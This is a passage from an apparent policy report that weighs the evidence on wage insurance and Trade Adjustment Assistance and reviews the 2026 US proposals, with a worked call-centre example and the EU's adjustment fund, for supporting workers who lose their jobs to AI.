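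The younger workers in the comparison could still enter TAA training, and people on full-time courses are unlikely to have jobs, so part of the early employment gap may reflect time spent in class. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern in the records of 2,030 displaced workers in Virginia. About 30 per cent of those aged 50 to 54 received wage insurance, while most of those aged 45 to 49 took training. For the first three years, the older group was more likely to be employed. After that, it was equally or slightly less likely to be employed, and its earnings were a smaller share of previous pay than the younger group's.

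Earnings and employment decline with age, so the Virginia comparison probably understates the benefit of wage insurance. It still raises the possibility that the $18,260 gain would shrink over a longer period, as people who trained began to benefit from the training. The national study covers only four years, so it cannot show whether this happens.

### What changes if many people lose their jobs at once

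Fewer than 0.3 per cent of people filing new UI claims were eligible for wage insurance during the study. State agencies paid workers directly, so employers generally did not know who was receiving it and had no reason to change their pay offers. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), the same economists' summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, warns that employers might offer less if they knew many applicants would receive a subsidy. If an employer cut an offer from $40,000 to $38,000, a worker who used to earn $50,000 would lose only $1,000 a year, and the government would pay the other $1,000.

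As with retraining, some participants could gain by taking jobs that other applicants would have got. If 1,000 clerks in one city competed for 300 vacancies, wage insurance might change who got the jobs without filling many more of them, and the government would save UI payments on one clerk but keep paying them to another. The study found similar effects in counties with high and low unemployment, which suggests that the programme did not depend on a strong local economy. But its participants were always a small share of the people looking for work, so that result is weak evidence about mass layoffs.

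### Trials in Canada and Germany

Wage-insurance trials elsewhere had weaker results. Canada's Earnings Supplement Project offered to replace 75 per cent of lost pay for two years for a random sample of displaced workers in five cities. This rate was more generous than the American one, but the effects were modest and the sample was small. Few people collected, partly because they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. In the American programme, over 40 per cent of eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks, according to the revised version of the study by Hyman and colleagues.

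Germany offered displaced workers aged 50 or older half of their lost pay in the first year and 30 per cent in the second. Researchers sent some workers information about the scheme to test whether few people used it because they didn't know about it. Awareness rose, but participation barely did, perhaps because people had to apply before starting the new job. The resulting estimates of the effect on employment were too imprecise to be useful.

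These trials are better evidence about restrictive rules than about wage insurance itself. The results of another Canadian scheme, the Self-Sufficiency Project, are closer to the American result. It paid people who found full-time work within a year half the gap between their earnings and a fixed benchmark. The scheme raised employment and earnings and paid for itself, though the benchmark did not depend on a person's previous earnings.

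### What the earnings ceiling means for office workers

AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) lists law, accounting, finance and software engineering among the professions that AI tools are entering. Many people who lost these jobs would earn more in their next job than the TAA earnings ceiling allows. A financial analyst whose pay fell from $90,000 to $60,000 would lose $30,000 a year and receive no wage insurance. A displaced customer service representative would be more likely to qualify, so the ceiling would direct help to the lower-paid workers among those exposed to AI.

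The ceiling also penalises workers who take slightly better jobs. If the analyst accepted $50,000, wage insurance would reach its $10,000 cap in six months, for a two-year total of $110,000. A job at $54,000, above the ceiling, would bring only $108,000. Hyman and his co-authors found no cluster of workers just below the ceiling, but people in their comparison group restarted work at about $32,000 a year, so few faced this choice. It would be common among better-paid office workers.

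Raising the ceiling alone would do little for them, because the cap would still limit the analyst with the $60,000 job to $10,000 in payments for $60,000 of pay lost over two years. Raising both would cost more per person. Higher earners pay more tax when they return to work, which might cover the extra cost, but the approved workers in the study had earned only about $45,000 on average, and just 17 per cent had a degree. The effects did not differ detectably by education, which is encouraging but weak evidence about people on much higher pay.

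The study's estimates are also specific to people who lost their jobs at about 50. Younger workers have more years to benefit from training, so wage insurance might draw some of them away from courses that would have helped them more. They might also be more willing to use the insurance to enter a new industry.

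## Proposals of 2026 to support workers displaced by AI

Wage insurance closed to new groups in 2022 along with the rest of Trade Adjustment Assistance, and Congress has not replaced either. Someone who loses a job to AI in late 2026 can claim ordinary unemployment insurance and whatever training the state offers. Members of Congress proposed several additions in 2026, but none had become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

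### Three plans that would charge the industry

Three Democratic plans would tax technology companies to help workers. Representative Greg Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August, and Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September. In October, Senator Ron Wyden released a draft of the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, with a companion draft that would tax data centres.

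| | Casar | Kelly | Wyden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would benefit | People hired into the jobs it funds | Workers, jobseekers and communities | Unemployed people generally, with extra help for those displaced by AI |
| What they would get | Jobs in building, infrastructure and care | Training, paid work that leads to a credential, a stronger safety net | Better UI, a jobseeker's allowance, pay while retraining |
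| Who would pay | Large AI companies | Large technology companies | Data-centre operators |
| What would trigger or raise payments | The tax rate rises with unemployment | For the safety net, losing a job through no fault of one's own | Losing a job; benefits last longer when unemployment is high |
| Status in early December | Introduced | Introduced | Draft |

Under Casar's tax, a company would owe the larger of two amounts. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, these would start at 2 per cent of the value of the company's tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, and 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services. A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe at least $300 million, and would owe more only if its tokens were worth more than $15 billion. The starting rates would apply while unemployment is 5 per cent or less, as it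 is now. Above that, the rates would rise with unemployment.

According to Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, unions and non-profit groups to create jobs. The summary includes no test of why an applicant is out of work, but the tax includes a similar test. A company that runs a model its developer has published for anyone to use would pay the tax only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, so tax officials would have to decide why the company's costs fell.

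The national unemployment rate also barely rises when employers hire fewer young people, so the tax could stay at its lowest level while many graduates struggled to find a first job.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill would put the tax revenue into a trust fund called the AI Horizon Fund. Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of supporters' statements, includes one from Erika McEntarfer, a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who praised the bill for covering workers from "those just starting out to those displaced mid-career". Such endorsements are not evidence that the programmes would work. Paid work with a credential would avoid the forgone wages that made TAA training costly for participants.

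Wyden's draft bill would set minimum standards for state unemployment insurance benefits and widen eligibility, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent. A rise from 4.0 to 8.5 per cent would mean about 7.5 million more unemployed people, about three times the highest industry-based estimate of jobs lost to Chinese imports. Job losses equal to that estimate would therefore not trigger the full extension on their own.

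A new programme in the same draft, Transition Wages, would support people displaced by AI while they retrain. Blake cites one report that it would provide up to 26 additional weeks of support and another that income support could last up to two years. The draft combines general help with help only for workers displaced by AI, so someone would have to decide who qualifies for the latter. Blake thinks the bill is unlikely to get through the Republican-controlled Finance Committee.

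*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November by the think tank Equitable Growth, is not tied to a bill. It argues that uncertainty about the speed and scale of job losses is no reason to delay helping workers. The organisation's earlier paper on TAA recommended fast help, choice for workers, and compensation combined with help finding new work. It also suggested considering aid for particular places, even if AI's effects are more spread out than those of imports.

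### Plans modelled on TAA

The closest thing in Congress to an AI version of TAA is a proposal to study one. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* in December 2025 with support from both parties. It would give the Labor Department $1 million to study a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program" and two years to publish the results. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the findings could arrive as late as 2029, and creating the programme would require another law.

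The study would cover the problems that slowed TAA. The department would have to consider how much evidence to require, whether workers should petition alone or in groups, and whether it could grant preliminary approval before finishing an investigation. The study would also consider using AI to help decide petitions and running pilots that assign help at random. Random assignment would be an improvement, because researchers never had it for TAA and still disagree about whether the programme raised earnings. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a similar study.

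Outside Congress, Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* sets out a more developed plan, AI Adjustment Insurance, which would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If AI caused large and lasting joblessness, the emphasis would shift to an income guarantee. The plan suits the uncertainty about how AI will affect jobs, but a government would have to recognise lasting joblessness early enough to make the change, and the earlier evidence on measurement suggests that recognising it could take years.

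### Disclosure and better data

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 brief from the AI policy research institute GovAI, identified six bills on AI and work introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. They mostly aim to improve data or support training. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether training programs could grow quickly enough if AI's effects came faster than those of earlier technologies.

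The PREPARE Act has the most detailed provisions for attributing job losses to AI. If AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, the employer's advance notice would have to describe the AI, estimate the percentage of job losses due to it and list any efforts to retrain staff. The Labor Department would issue guidance on making the estimate, and a good-faith figure would satisfy the law. These estimates would be more useful than a yes-or-no answer about whether AI contributed, though employers would still be judging the causes of their own layoffs.

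The bill would also add questions to federal surveys, including the CPS, about how often and how intensively people use AI. Researchers could then test the assumption that occupations with high exposure scores use AI more, which is the weakest part of the calculations of how much displacement the surveys could have missed. The Labor Department would publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations, each with a range, and later compare them with actual employment.

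A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the bill in July. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, urged Congress to add occupations to the wage records that employers already file. Researchers could then see whether a displaced clerk's next job was also clerical.

Other disclosure bills are pending. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, went to committee in November 2025. A House bill would require large employers and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, according to Osmonbekov. Warner introduced two bills of his own in 2026. The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would set up a federal framework for sharing public data on AI and work, and the *National Workforce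 Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create a board to support training.

### The case for targeting by cause

The best reason to treat AI job losses separately is that the work may not come back. A waiter laid off in a recession can usually find similar work when the economy recovers, so a few months of benefits may be enough. A translator whose clients have all switched to software may need a new occupation. Michael Ryan, a finance writer, told Blake that finding another job and rebuilding a career are "two very different problems".

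This has some historical support. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an essay that opposes targeting, cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on the automation of telephone exchanges. Later generations found other work, but the operators employed at the time suffered.

Targeting also provides more money per worker from a fixed budget. At the 2026 rate, employers attribute about 155,000 announced job cuts a year to AI. A fund of $10 billion a year could spend about $64,000 on each of those workers, enough for a long course and support while studying. The same fund would provide about $9,100 each if shared among the 1.1 million long-tenured workers displaced in a typical recent year. However, the calculation relies on employers' explanations, and a $64,000 benefit would give workers and employers good reason to blame AI.

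Taxing AI companies to support displaced workers would turn Kaldor's hypothetical compensation into real payments, because these companies profit from the same change that puts some people out of work. Casar argues that the tax would also help offset a tax advantage companies now get for automating a job. If TAA did soften opposition to trade, as three studies suggest, visible help for people displaced by AI might similarly make the technology more acceptable.

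Governments can make AI companies pay for support without testing who lost a job to AI. They can tax the companies and spend the money on everyone who is out of work, and Casar's bill comes close to doing so. The case for testing each layoff therefore has to rest on workers displaced by AI needing more help than other displaced workers. The evidence for that is weaker, because people displaced for other reasons can also have large, lasting losses.

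### The case for helping everyone

Making aid depend on what caused a job loss delays money that unemployed people need at once and excludes people who were harmed indirectly, as happened under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

Nobody knows which workers will need help. The Argument recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested a decade ago that nobody should train as a radiologist because AI would replace them. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. If Congress had set up wage or training subsidies for radiologists, it would have spent the money on people who didn't need it. Unemployment insurance already exists in every state and pays people regardless of which technology or recession put them out of work.

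A separate programme also depends on Congress to keep it running. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* raises this risk, along with the difficulty of setting eligibility rules. After TAA's authority lapsed, for example, petitions piled up unexamined while ordinary UI kept paying. *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, from the workers' rights group NELP, draws a similar lesson from the pandemic, when Congress added a patchwork of new programmes instead of reforming UI.

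The weakness of this position is that existing UI falls far short of what displaced workers lose. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that UI dates from the 1930s and was never a retraining programme. It also stops when a person returns to work, however little the new job pays. General support would therefore have to include training or wage insurance to match what TAA offered, and it would cost far more because many more people would qualify.

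On balance, the argument against a causal test is strongest for the first months of income support, when delay does the most harm. It is weaker for long and expensive retraining, where a government that cannot pay for everyone has to choose whom to support. But it could choose based on how long someone had held the lost job or whether similar vacancies exist, both of which are easier to establish than the employer's reasons for cutting the job.

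### A petition from a call centre

Suppose Congress revived TAA's test for AI, so that a group of workers qualified if their employer's use of AI "contributed importantly" to their layoffs. A group of laid-off customer-service agents then petitions the Labor Department. Their company had 400 agents, who answered a million enquiries a month, or 2,500 each. Over the next year, the company lost customers and monthly enquiries fell to 900,000. It also installed a chatbot that now resolves 240,000 of those without an agent. The remaining 660,000 need 264 agents, so the company has laid off 136.

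An investigator with access to the company's records could divide up the losses:

jobs lost to fewer enquiries = 100,000 ÷ 2,500 = 40

jobs lost to the chatbot = 240,000 ÷ 2,500 = 96

The chatbot accounts for 71 per cent of the layoffs, which would easily meet the test. Useful evidence would include the software contract, the chatbot's logs, monthly enquiry counts and any staffing plan that compared the software's cost with the wages saved. Because the group petitions together, the agent would not have to prove that the chatbot took over her own calls.

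The calculation is less certain if the chatbot takes the easy enquiries and leaves the difficult ones to the agents. If each agent can then answer only 2,200 enquiries a month, the company needs 300 agents and lays off 100. The loss of customers still accounts for 40 of those layoffs, so the chatbot's share falls to 60 per cent. The group would still qualify, but a small change in one assumption could matter a lot to an employer that had to state an exact percentage in a layoff notice.

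The records cannot show what the company would have done without the chatbot. Its managers might have been about to send the same work to a cheaper call centre abroad, in which case most of the agents would have lost their jobs anyway. The records would be even less help if the company had no chatbot but lost its largest client to a rival that did, because they would contain only a cancelled contract, while the proof that AI was responsible would be in the rival's files.

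The investigator also could not rely on the employer's account of a layoff. A company that pays nothing towards the benefits could blame AI to help its former staff, but if attributing a layoff to AI raised its taxes, it would have reason to blame lost customers instead.

An exposure score would not show whether AI caused the 136 layoffs under investigation, because every customer service representative in the country has the same score, including those at companies that have never used a chatbot. The outcome of a worker's claim could also depend on which AI model the government used for scoring.

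A score could still help with preliminary approval, one of the options in the PREPARE Act's study. The department might start paying anyone from a highly exposed occupation whose employer had cited AI, then check the records. Occupation alone would be a very loose test, since highly exposed occupations account for about 30 per cent of California's UI claims.

Suppose the company had also planned to hire 60 trainees but cancelled the recruitment because of the chatbot. If 3,000 people would have applied, the records might prove that 60 jobs disappeared, but not who would have got them. Each would-be applicant lost, on average, a 2 per cent chance of a job. A 22-year-old among them with no former employer, layoff date or group of colleagues to petition with would have no claim under a TAA-style test.

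This gap is serious because the payroll evidence of AI's effects points mainly to slower hiring of young people. Ordinary unemployment insurance would not help new entrants either, since it requires a record of earnings. An earlier version of Wyden's unemployment bill included a jobseeker's allowance of $250 a week that was open to people entering the labour force (Senate Finance Committee, 2023). If the 2026 draft keeps that rule, a 22-year-old looking for a first job could claim the allowance without proving that AI had affected their search. The PREPARE Act's study would also cover jobseekers affected by AI, but it would have to identify another way for them to qualify.

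### Europe gave up its trade test

The European Union created the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund in 2006 to help workers who lost their jobs because of major changes in world trade. National governments apply on behalf of groups of workers, and the fund pays part of the cost of training, job-search help and support for starting a business. At first, an application normally had to involve at least 1,000 redundancies.

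Many workers lost their jobs in the financial crisis for reasons that had little to do with trade, so in 2009 the EU relaxed the fund's trade test. It temporarily admitted workers hurt by the crisis and lowered the usual threshold to 500 redundancies. That exception expired at the end of 2011, and the rules for 2014 to 2020 brought it back. Congress had also widened TAA one group at a time. Since 2021, the EU fund has accepted large restructurings whatever their cause, including automation, and the usual threshold is 200 redundancies.

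The change has not caused a surge in spending. The 2021 rules let the fund spend up to €186 million a year in 2018 prices, but governments claimed much less, and in 2024 the EU cut the limit to €30 million. This is only limited evidence of what general support would cost in the United States, because European governments have to apply and pay part of the bill, and unemployment was low in the years after the change. A benefit that individuals could claim directly would probably attract far more people.

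Ending the trade test did not remove every source of delay, because each award still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, criticised slow approvals in 2013 and found that about a third of the money had gone on income support that national governments would have paid anyway. The call centre's 136 agents would no longer have to show why they lost their jobs, but there would normally be too few of them for their government to apply.
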